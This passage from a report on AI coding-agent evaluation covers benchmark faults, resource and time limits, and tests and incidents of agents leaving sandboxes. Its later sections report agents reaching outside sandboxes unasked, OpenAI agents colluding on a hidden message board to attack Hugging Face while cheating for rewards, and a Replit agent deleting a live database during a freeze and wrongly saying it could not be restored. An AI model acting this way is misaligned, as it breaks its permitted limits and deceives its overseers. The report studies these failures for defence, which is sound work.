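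How a task is repaired affects what it measures. The AI company Z.ai had earlier corrected 11 of the same tasks, mostly by rewriting the instructions to state what the tests check. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution. They argue that this keeps the task as hard as its author intended, whereas fuller instructions give away part of the answer.

Language models were useful for finding suspicious tasks but couldn't replace the maintainers. The automatic review flagged 20 of the 28 tasks that the maintainers ultimately repaired, along with 15 that they left alone. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because the review had helped to produce the list of repairs.

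A trial on another benchmark, Harbor-Index, was a cleaner test because people checked all 34 sampled tasks, including those the models had passed as sound. They confirmed faults in 12 of the 14 tasks the models had flagged. They also found faults the models had missed, such as an incorrect reference answer and a question with two plausible right answers. Similar faults could well remain among the 445 SWE-bench Pro tasks that OpenAI's filter cleared.

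Readers usually have no audit to consult. Epoch AI launched a programme of benchmark reviews in October 2026, which Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief*. Under this programme, Epoch AI rates SWE-bench Verified as "Flawed" on its page for that benchmark. In a later issue, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported one new "Verified" rating and three more "Flawed" ones. Epoch AI could not reach a verdict on four other benchmarks because too little information about them had been published.

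### When a fault changes the ranking

The repairs to Terminal-Bench raised some agents' scores by as much as 12 points but left the ranking almost unchanged. Buchanan and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For n agents without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)),

where d is the number of places an agent moved. The result for the 19 agents was 0.958. This is the value that would result if twelve agents had each moved two places and the other seven had stayed put. In fact, some moved by three.

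A verifier that has the same error rates for every agent changes their scores but not their order. With Datacurve's error rates for SWE-bench Pro, two agents whose true success rates are 10 points apart would score 6.75 points apart. Someone could still use the ranking to choose between them, but neither score would accurately measure how much work an agent can finish without help.

Verifier errors can change the ranking of agents when they affect some agents more than others. Suppose agent A produces correct solutions in 60% of its runs and agent B in 55%. The verifier accepts 8.5% of wrong solutions from both, but it rejects 24% of A's correct solutions and only 10% of B's. A then scores 49% and B scores 53%.

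Such a difference could arise because B happens to structure its code as the project's developers do, or because it memorized the human fix during training. An overly strict test rewards memorization because it passes the developers' solution but fails an equally good one that an agent worked out itself. Contamination and poor tests can therefore distort scores more together than either would alone.

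Terminal-Bench had a milder version of this problem. Of the 28 repaired tasks, 19 were rated hard, and repairing a hard task helps only the agents that can solve it. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained over 7 points more than the general trend predicted and climbed three places, while the two weakest agents scored slightly lower than before. The faulty verifiers had understated the strong agents' lead. A gap of a few points between neighbours on the old leaderboard was therefore weak evidence of which agent was better, although it separated strong agents from weak ones well.

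### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

Even a perfect set of tests checks only what a program does. An agent could fix the yen totals by pasting the same rounding rule into six places and pass all 42 tests, but the code would be harder to maintain.

Cognition's FrontierCode, released in June 2026, measures whether a project's maintainers would merge an agent's change. More than 20 open-source developers built its 150 tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). For every task, the maintainer writes a rubric, gives each criterion a weight and marks as blockers the criteria that a change must meet to be merged. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution scores the weighted share of criteria it meets.

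In the yen example, an agent that met every blocker but wrote hard-to-read code might score 0.8. An agent that fixed the totals equally well but also rewrote an unrelated file could fail a blocker on scope and score 0.

Many of the criteria are still automatic. Ordinary tests check behaviour, and the project's own tools check formatting. To check the agent's new tests, the grader runs them on the old, faulty code, where they should fail. Other checks limit which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may change. Where solutions can reasonably differ, a language model adapts the tests to the agent's choices, so an agent that never wrote `round_total` could still pass. A language model also checks the code's style against the maintainer's written instructions. Both uses keep rigid tests from failing good work, but they also let the model's mistakes affect the grade.

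One of the published tasks, from a C++ project, requires a new function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints every warning in the same way. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way. But if a maintainer later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch failed.

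The objection to the patch is reasonable, but FrontierCode gives it a zero, the same score as a patch that doesn't work at all. In an ordinary review, the maintainer would probably leave a comment, and the agent could correct the lines in a minute. FrontierCode's scores are therefore better evidence of how often a change is acceptable as first submitted than of how much effort an agent saves. SWE-CoWork has a similarly strict rule, and GPT-6 Astra completed few assignments under it despite passing most of the tests for new behaviour.

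At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50, using as little as a quarter of the tokens. Cognition highlighted the 13.4% as a sign of how far models have to go, but the other two figures imply that Opus 4.8 scored roughly 87% on the easiest 50 tasks. The low score therefore depends at least as much on the choice of tasks as on the strict grading.

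Cognition checked its rubrics with unusual care. Each author had to write an incomplete solution designed to pass, a valid solution that differed from the reference, and four more solutions of varying quality to check that the scores spread out properly. The company reports that this improved accuracy by 81%, but it describes the improvement in one place as a lower false-positive rate than SWE-bench Pro's and in another as fewer false positives and false negatives than other leading benchmarks. Outsiders can't determine which claim is right because Cognition doesn't plan to release the tasks.

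### Grading by hand

Some work has no tests, so someone who knows what good work looks like has to judge it. Epoch AI has graded models this way on tasks from its own staff. In the October 2026 round, which Mantell and Stewart describe, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

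Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the rubric items that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met mainly the easier items. Any of these pieces would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

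A partial score can mislead. In one example, GPT-6 Astra was assigned a small pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A rubric could still award points for completing the experiment and writing it up clearly, even though the conclusion was wrong and someone had to read the work closely to notice.

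In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a round of tests that included these newer models. None of the six models tested met this one employer's standard for its staff, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Stricter grading may not be the only reason those two fell short, since most of Epoch AI's tasks involve research or design, which ordinary coding benchmarks don't test.

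Hand grading is slow, which keeps the number of tasks small, and it applies only one organisation's standard. Epoch AI also changes the set of tasks as models improve. Before publishing the October results, it removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks once models can usually do them, models will continue to fail nearly all the remaining tasks, no matter how much of the staff's work they have taken over.

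## How the test machine affects the score

A verifier grades whatever the agent leaves behind, so a run that the machine stops early usually fails, even if the agent was close to a correct solution. Some faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 had limits that were too tight, but limits on memory, time and network access can also change the score on a task without faults.

### Guaranteed memory and the hard limit

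Evaluators often run many containers at once on a shared group of machines. Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, lets them set how much memory to reserve for each container (the "request") and the most it may use (the "limit"). Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers* explains that a container can exceed its request whenever the machine has memory to spare. If it exceeds its limit, the operating system may kill one of its processes, but only when it detects that memory is short, so the same overuse may end one run and not another. The system slows down a container that reaches its processor limit but doesn't kill it.

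Suppose the container in the yen example has a memory request of 4 GB. The agent normally uses 3 GB, but running the project's tests raises memory use to 4.5 GB for two seconds. If the limit is 12 GB, the tests finish and the agent reads the results. If the limit is also 4 GB, the system may kill the tests or shut down the whole container.

An evaluator can set the resource request and limit equal by accident, because Kubernetes normally uses the limit as the request when a configuration gives only a limit.

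### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic ran into this problem when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task, and Anthropic had set this as both the guaranteed amount and the maximum for each container. The leaderboard ran on a different sandboxing service, which let containers temporarily exceed the recommended amount.

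Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, describes the experiment that followed. The company ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from the strict one it had been using to no limit at all. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same. Infrastructure errors fell at every step, but the success rate followed a different pattern:

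| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Up to three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points above baseline (p < 0.01) |

Between the first two rows, the extra memory prevented almost two-thirds of the errors but did not clearly raise the score. Most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway, because the agent was not on the way to a correct solution when it hit the memory limit. In this range, more memory makes the test more reliable because it prevents accidental crashes without making the tasks easier.

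Between the second and third rows, errors fell by only 1.6 more points, but success rose by almost 4. Even if every run saved from a crash had succeeded, those runs would explain less than half of the gain. The rest must come largely from agents doing things they could not do before, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive test suites.

One task, bn-fit-modify, asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing the usual Python data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's built-in tools, which takes far less memory. Both approaches can work under a generous limit, but only the second can work under a tight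 one. The two limits therefore test different things. Both are reasonable tests, but a programmer with an ordinary laptop would probably install the packages.

Anthropic also varied the memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten runs of each. Scores rose by only 1.54 points when the agent had five times the baseline memory, probably because these tasks need less memory. On Terminal-Bench, the effect went in the same direction for other Anthropic models but varied in size, and the company had not rigorously tested other developers' models. The 6-point difference therefore shows how large the effect can be, but readers cannot use it to correct other scores.

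Other details of the container can matter as much as its memory limit. Buchanan and colleagues recount that Z.ai, besides correcting instructions, adjusted the containers for all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks to work with Claude Code. It installed a system package whose absence had crashed the agent. On one task it also reduced the number of processor cores visible to the container, because parallel software builds had been using up the memory. Z.ai reports that these container fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

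### Time limits

Time limits can have a much larger effect than memory. Buchanan and colleagues found that over half of the failed runs they examined on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Gemini CLI, although the two harnesses also ran different models. The verifier still grades the work after a timeout, and 11.8% of timed-out runs passed, so some agents had finished the task but were still working when time ran out.

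The researchers then gave some agents up to 32 times the normal time limit. Under the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, Terminal-Bench's basic harness. The extra time closed most of that gap, and for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini it shrank a 30-point gap to 5. Codex had scored higher mostly because it was faster. In Vals AI's results on SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, a slow, bare harness outscored the faster commercial ones. A shorter time limit could have reversed that order.

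At the longest time limit, few runs timed out except those of the smallest models, but every agent still left some tasks unsolved. Those failures are better evidence of what the agents can't do than failures at shorter limits.

The Terminal-Bench team treated time as part of a task's difficulty. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes a submission from the agent OB-1 that seemed to qualify for first place but had used a flat limit of 30 minutes, when most tasks allowed five. This gave the agent more time on 75 of the 80 tasks. The team removed the score and asked for new runs under the proper limits, and OB-1 came first again.

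An agent also gets further in a fixed time when the model's provider answers its requests faster. Anthropic noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the service was slower when it was busy, but didn't measure the effect. A model's developer can reserve machines for its own tests, which outside evaluators can't easily do, so under tight time limits the same model might score higher in the developer's tests than in anyone else's.

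Laboratories sometimes report results under more than one time limit. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with standard time limits and a memory ceiling of three times the guaranteed amount, according to the summary page *Terminal-Bench 2.0*. In the model's system card, Anthropic also reported 92.1% with four-hour limits and the task repairs then available for version 2.1. The company argued that differences in speed could obscure real progress under the original limits. But it changed both the tasks and the time limits, and in the later study by Buchanan and colleagues, the repairs alone raised some agents' scores by up to 12 points. The 10-point rise therefore doesn't measure how much the extra time helped.

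### Terminal-Bench 4.0

Terminal-Bench 3.0, a new and harder set of 74 tasks, came out in July 2026. Some of its tasks had budgets too small for the work. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), by one of the benchmark's reviewers, explains that these tasks had passed every check before release. Reviewers noticed the problem only when they looked at what agents did across the whole set.

Version 4.0 followed in August. The Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method, running tasks with plenty of spare resources and then choosing limits that didn't affect the scores. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's article, ran the calibration experiments. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach.

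The team also repaired 19 tasks and removed eight, leaving 66. Two of the removed tasks had become too easy, two led models to refuse, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved problems with quality or compatibility.

Six models have published results on both versions in the same harness. The earlier scores are from the Terminal-Bench team's announcement of version 3.0, and the later ones are from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page:

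| Model | Harness | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Claude Code | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 14.6% | 12.4% |

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were almost level on version 3.0 but are 7 points apart on version 4.0. The removed tasks can explain only part of Fable 5's gain. Its old score equals about 25 of 74 tasks. Even if it had failed all eight tasks that were later removed, it would have passed 25 of the remaining 66, or 38%. The other 6 or 7 points must come from the repairs, the larger budgets, different model settings or chance, and the two sets of scores aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

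Sonnet 5 did slightly worse despite the longer time limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the whole benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and sometimes hit the maximum number of tokens for a single response. The team had not turned on a setting that raises this maximum to 128,000 tokens, and acknowledges that doing so might have helped. A token limit can therefore cut a run short, much as a time limit can.

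Because every task now allows eight hours, programmers can no longer learn much from the score about how long an agent takes. The leaderboard partly makes up for this by listing tokens and cost separately. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both score 58.2%, but the full set of runs cost about $3,300 for Astra and $600 for Sol. *Terminal-Bench Challenges*, a separate set of projects that Terminal-Bench (2026) introduced in June, has no time or resource limits. Agents build an entire codebase from scratch, which can take days and cost over $1,000 per task.

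The jump from 3.0 to 4.0 follows a numbering rule the team adopted with version 3.0. If maintainers change the tasks or the agent's resources, such as memory, the first number goes up and evaluators must run every agent again. If they change the verifiers, the second number goes up and evaluators only need to regrade the saved work. Other changes, such as corrections to the documentation, raise the third number, and old scores remain valid.

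### Keeping the answers away from the agent

The test machine also has to keep the tests and reference solutions out of the agent's reach, which it failed to do in the first runs at Databricks.

*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* avoids this by keeping the answers out of the container while the agent works. The container is built from the visible workspace alone, and the grading files are copied in from a separate folder only after the agent has stopped. Every task is packaged this way, so evaluators don't have to remember to switch on a protection.

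Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has run the agent in one container and copied its finished files to another for grading. Copying the files also makes the numbering rule practical, because maintainers can correct a verifier and regrade old work without paying for new runs.

Neither arrangement helps if the solution is on the internet. Epoch AI cuts off network access for this reason when it runs SWE-bench Verified, but programmers' own agents usually have a connection and use it to read documentation or install packages. Terminal-Bench leaves the internet open and instructs agents not to look for solutions to the specific task. Its team calls this "surprisingly effective", but agents can still disobey the instruction. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* reported that some runs on version 2.0 had used published solutions, and announced that a language model would review every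 passing run in a submission. Runs found to have used published solutions would score zero. Reviewing runs afterwards keeps the test realistic, but the scores then depend on how many cases the reviewer catches.

*DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) tests whether an agent remembers what it learned in earlier sessions on the same project. For example, a reviewer might ask for a particular marker in all future code of a certain kind, and the agent passes a later task only if it reproduces the marker exactly. Singh describes the benchmark's protections with unusual precision. The containers hold no tests, reference solutions or records of the earlier sessions, but Singh writes that "we do not claim network isolation".

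Open network access probably matters less here than it would for a public bug fix, because the markers are random and a web search wouldn't reveal them. In the second of two studies, agents without a memory system passed 21 of 180 final tasks, while agents with a word-for-word record of earlier events passed 82. The agents without memory should have done much better if the answers had been easy to find elsewhere.

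### What a benchmark should disclose

Anthropic recommends publishing both the guaranteed memory and the hard limit for each task, since a single figure leaves other evaluators to guess how strictly to enforce it. Its experiment and the other cases above suggest a longer list:

- the processor, the number of cores and the two memory settings;
- the time and token limits, and whether the agent knows about them;
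- what the agent can reach over the network, and when the grading files enter the container;
- the version of the harness, the model's settings and the company that serves the model;
- which failed runs count towards the score, and how many the evaluator left out.

Some benchmarks already publish many details of their test setup. *ProjDevBench* (2026) gives its agents at most 8 GB of memory and four cores, with full internet access. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs run faster, specifies the exact processor, the range of cores and memory for its tasks, and an eight-hour limit. The processor matters especially for this benchmark because the score depends on how fast the finished program runs.

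Tencent records the model settings and turns off web search in both of its harnesses. It also discloses that its own model, HY-3, ran on Tencent's service while all the others ran through third parties, which may have affected the results. In an extra test, preserving HY-3's reasoning from one turn to the next raised its coding score by 3.8 points in one harness and 1.9 in the other.

How the evaluator counts crashes can change a score even if the machine stays the same. Suppose that of an agent's 100 attempts, 50 succeed, 40 fail and 10 crash. Its score is 50% if the crashes count as failures and 56% if the evaluator leaves them out. Leaving them out can also make the remaining attempts easier on average, because demanding tasks are more likely to run out of memory and crash.

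Evaluators have different rules for which failed runs to count. *Accelerate Bench* excludes runs interrupted by outside services or the infrastructure but keeps those in which the agent used too much memory. Anthropic counted many crashes from memory use as infrastructure errors, and its experiment showed that the number of these crashes depends heavily on the memory limit. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), which compares a new agent design with Codex CLI, keeps every error in the score and lists them all. Five Terminal-Bench tasks timed out during testing for both agents, which lowered both scores but didn't change the difference between them. Buchanan and colleagues removed infrastructure failures, about 27% of the original runs, before they analysed timeouts. When failures are that common, the decision to exclude them could change a score by more than the gap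 between two agents.

Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the test settings are known and matched. That threshold comes from experiments with memory and processing power, mostly on one benchmark. It is too low when time limits differ, because changing the time limit moved GPT-5.4's score in one harness by far more than 3 points. It may be too strict for agents tested under the same conditions. Opus 5.5 leads Sonnet 5.5 by 3 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with the same resources and harness, so random variation between runs is a more likely source of error than the machine. If the two scores had come from separate company announcements, a 3-point lead would be much weaker evidence.

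## Tests of whether agents stay inside a sandbox

A benchmark's published network setting shows what access the evaluator meant to allow, but agents can sometimes reach more, as they did at Databricks. A tester can attack the sandbox directly. They can also test an agent's ability to escape by telling it to try, or its inclination to escape by giving it routine work and watching whether it leaves the sandbox unasked.

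### Whether the sandbox holds

To compare sandboxes, a tester runs the same attacks against each one and counts how many get through. A sandbox that blocks them all might still fail to block a new attack.

TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5*, from September 2026, compares four sandboxes. TNG built a fake app, planted invented secrets inside and outside its folder, and told agents running on models such as Claude Opus and Sonnet to break each sandbox's rules. Six tests covered reading secret keys, reading or writing outside the folder, reaching the internet, sending data out and running dangerous commands. TNG turned off the coding tools' own permission checks, so only the sandbox could block the agent. None of the four blocked everything, but TNG considers each better than no sandbox.

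How much a gap in a sandbox matters depends on what the user wants to protect. In one product, an agent could destroy the contents of its container but couldn't touch the host machine. A user who can rebuild the container in a minute may not mind.

TNG made two of the four products, including OMAC. It describes gaps in every product except OMAC, although it says that none of the four blocked everything. It doesn't say how many times it ran each test. Because language models carried out the attacks, a failed attack could mean that the sandbox held or that the agent missed a way through.

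Researchers seldom make even this kind of comparison. In Rashidi's survey, five papers propose or evaluate isolation systems and six deal with permissions, but rival designs are almost never tested on a shared benchmark. The designers of one sandbox report that it intercepted every high-risk command in their own evaluation. Without a common set of attacks, nobody can tell whether that sandbox is unusually strong or the test was unusually easy.

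Independent attacks have exposed weaknesses in some widely used protections. Rashidi describes a study that tried to bypass 1,709 lists of forbidden commands collected from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists proved fragile, depending on the type of attempt. None of the isolation papers retested its own defence in this way. At the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks on the model alone and attacks that needed an unsafe mode.

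Rashidi also found that every enforcement system in the survey relies on the person who writes its rules, and that none deals with mistakes in those rules. A sandbox can enforce its settings perfectly and still allow internet access because someone chose the wrong setting.

### Whether an agent can get out

To test whether agents can escape a sandbox, evaluators give different models the same sandboxes and instruction, then count the escapes. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 scenarios in which evaluators tell agents to break out of containers. Leading models often escaped from badly configured containers, but none solved the hardest scenarios.

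A low score on such a test is reassuring only for agents given no more tokens than the test allowed. In AISI's tests, models escaped more often when they were given more tokens, so a model that fails under a small token limit may escape under a larger one. Anthropic has also seen Claude models "helpfully" leave a sandbox to complete a task without being told to leave it.

### Whether an agent tries to get out

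*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) presents Anthropic's test of whether agents leave a sandbox without being asked to. The team built 26 deliberately weakened sandboxes. In each, the agent receives a routine software task that would be easier with something outside the sandbox, such as a file, a credential or an imitation internet service.

The instructions never give the agent permission to leave the sandbox, but they may include a deadline, a warning about the consequences of failure or a request for a thorough search. Different combinations of these elements produce more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, so every model faces the same test. The weakened sandboxes run inside a hardened one to protect real systems, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). Anthropic tested six Claude models without the safeguards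 that its products normally include.

Siren distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using outside material, and misaligned use of that material. Suppose an agent needs a table of currencies that its container lacks, and a copy lies outside the sandbox. If the agent looks outside, or tries to, it has reached outside, even if it then stops and tells the user. If it uses the table to finish the job, it has used outside material. That use is misaligned if no reasonable reading of the task would allow it.

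Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that the four newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5, reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios and made misaligned use of what they found in 0.6% to 1.6%. In 1,700 scenarios, that would be roughly 360 to 540 cases of reaching outside for each model, and 10 to 27 of misaligned use. Even if the model with the highest rate of misaligned use had the lowest rate of reaching outside, more than nine in ten of its cases of reaching outside would not have led to misaligned use.

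The higher rate matters most to whoever runs the sandbox. They can't know in advance what an undiscovered gap exposes, so an agent that explores one is a problem even if it means well. The lower rate is better evidence of how the agent treats things it has no permission to use, but it is harder for outsiders to check because it depends on a judgement about what counts as a reasonable reading of the task.

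In Siren, misaligned use fell from 25.8% of scenarios with Mythos 5 to 12.7% with Mythos 5.1. According to 杨, Anthropic isn't sure why the newer models do better but thinks that training them to respect boundaries may have helped. If the training tasks resembled Siren's, the models may do less well in unfamiliar situations. In a separate escape evaluation of over 1,800 scenarios, use of outside material also fell, from 39% of scenarios with Mythos 5 to 3.1% with Mythos 5.2.

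### What the instructions changed

Anthropic also varied the instructions and the agent's tools. Faisal gives these effects on how often models reached outside:

| Change | Reaching outside |
|---|---|
| Name the type of sandbox and list six rules | 68–96% less often |
| Remove deadlines and warnings about cost | Changed by at most 6 percentage points |
| Remove text that grants broad authority or asks for a thorough search | 23–26 points lower in five of six models |
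| Add a tool for reporting weaknesses | 7–33 points lower |
| Combine the rules, the reporting tool and auto mode | 0–3.7% of scenarios |

The first row gives relative reductions, so a model that had reached outside in 30% of scenarios would do so in 1.2% to 9.6% of them with the rules in place. For the four newest models, 杨 puts the rate with rules at about 2% or lower. One of the rules tells the agent to stop and say so when the task needs something it wasn't given. Auto mode, a safeguard in many of Anthropic's products, checks an agent's actions before they run.

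Broad instructions had a large effect on the results, while pressure had little. Agents apparently often treated a grant of authority or a request to search thoroughly as permission to look beyond the sandbox. The range of 21% to 32% therefore depends partly on the mix of instructions in Anthropic's prompts.

Every sandbox in Siren has a gap. Siren compares agents with and without rules in these sandboxes, but never compares rules with a sandbox that has no gap. It therefore can't support Faisal's conclusion that plainly stated rules "do more than any wall". According to 杨, Anthropic itself warns that these measures don't replace configuring the sandbox properly and repairing it.

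Neither of Siren's rates measures how often agents reach outside their sandboxes in real use. An agent at work can do so only if its sandbox has a gap, and it has little reason to unless something useful lies beyond. If both conditions held in one session in 1,000, an agent that reached outside in a quarter of those sessions would do so in one session in 4,000 overall. Siren estimates how often agents reach outside when both conditions hold, but not how often the conditions hold. The models it tested also lacked their usual safeguards, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

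The results are most useful for comparing models and prompts under the same conditions. Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before release to decide which behaviours to address.

### Evaluations that reached real systems

In July and August 2026, several laboratories disclosed that models had acted on real organisations' systems during tests. These were cybersecurity evaluations, in which the models had orders to attack something, so they say little about how often a coding agent would do this during routine work. They do show how a boundary that testers took for granted can fail. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) warns against treating them as one repeated failure, and the causes did differ:

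| Tests | Intended boundary | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tests | No internet, and no contact between agents | Agents found ways around the controls |
| Irregular's tests of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI models | No internet | A misconfiguration left it open |
| Tests of a Moonshot AI model | Approved destinations only | The approved list was too broad |
| AISI's tests of seven models | Open internet, with limits on what agents should do | Some agents went beyond those limits |

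Irregular, a company that tests models for several laboratories, acknowledges in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that internet access was "unintentionally made available". Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Irregular's statement that this wasn't a "sandbox escape". That description is fair, since the models needed no special skill to use a connection that was already open. A simple check of the sandbox could have found the fault before any model ran.

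*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents, involving six runs. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January, among records its first search had missed. In every case, Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed that the connection was open until Anthropic searched its old records.

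Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It revised that view in September, after further experiments suggested that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. The company still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The two explanations are compatible, since the models misused a connection that should not have been open.

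Agents at OpenAI got around controls and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. METR cautions that it had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, for much of its analysis of more than a thousand long records.

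OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns in the models' behaviour that contributed to the incident: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. Those 198 were 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

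Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, which gave persistent agents a reason to look for another way to succeed.

In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who led the response to a related security problem in July didn't know how significant this was. The case also shows that testing one agent in one sandbox is not enough. A container may keep a single agent away from the host machine while a service that many containers share lets their agents exchange messages. Evaluators who run hundreds of agents at once have to test whether agents can communicate through shared services.

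AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to see what they can do. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports 19 actions outside the test's intended scope, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, in 10 of 122 runs. The agents already had internet access, so these actions were not escapes, and a stronger sandbox would have prevented them only by closing the connection AISI wanted open.

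Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure was a lack of monitoring. AISI had general monitoring, which detected unusual network traffic, but nothing built specifically to watch the evaluation as it ran.

### Checking the boundary before a test

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify that configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape before the evaluation starts, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. This uses a test of the model's ability to escape as a check on the sandbox, with the same model that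 the organisation is about to evaluate.

The builder of the yen benchmark could start with two much simpler checks. Before launching an agent, the builder tries to contact an outside address from inside the container and to open the folder that holds the hidden tests. Both attempts should fail. The builder then repeats the checks whenever the container, the harness or a connected service changes, because a change can make a safe setting unsafe. These checks can't prove that the sandbox is secure, but they would catch an open connection like the one that Anthropic and Irregular missed.

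Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that every task can be solved, which builders of coding benchmarks often do by using a known correct answer. This keeps impossible tasks from distorting the score and removes one reason for an agent to look for a way around the task.

Anthropic recommends that prompts give an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than make a claim, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves the connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies but the claim is false. An agent that believes the claim may conclude that a real website is part of the exercise, as Claude models repeatedly said they did in the incidents at Irregular.

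Adding instructions about boundaries to an ordinary coding benchmark makes the task a little less like daily work, because developers' requests usually state only the problem, as Kim and colleagues found. Siren's results suggest that a few sentences of such instructions can change an agent's behaviour considerably, so evaluators who add them should publish the exact wording with the machine's other settings.

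## Tests of whether agents keep to what was asked

A sandbox can't stop an agent from misusing access that its work requires. An agent that maintains a database needs permission to change it, and the same permission may let it delete the data.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a platform for building software from plain-language descriptions. Fortune (2025) reported that, during a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that the database couldn't be rolled back, but he recovered the data himself. The agent had access to the live database, and the freeze didn't block its commands. Replit's chief executive later announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better recovery tools and a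 planning-only mode for the agent.

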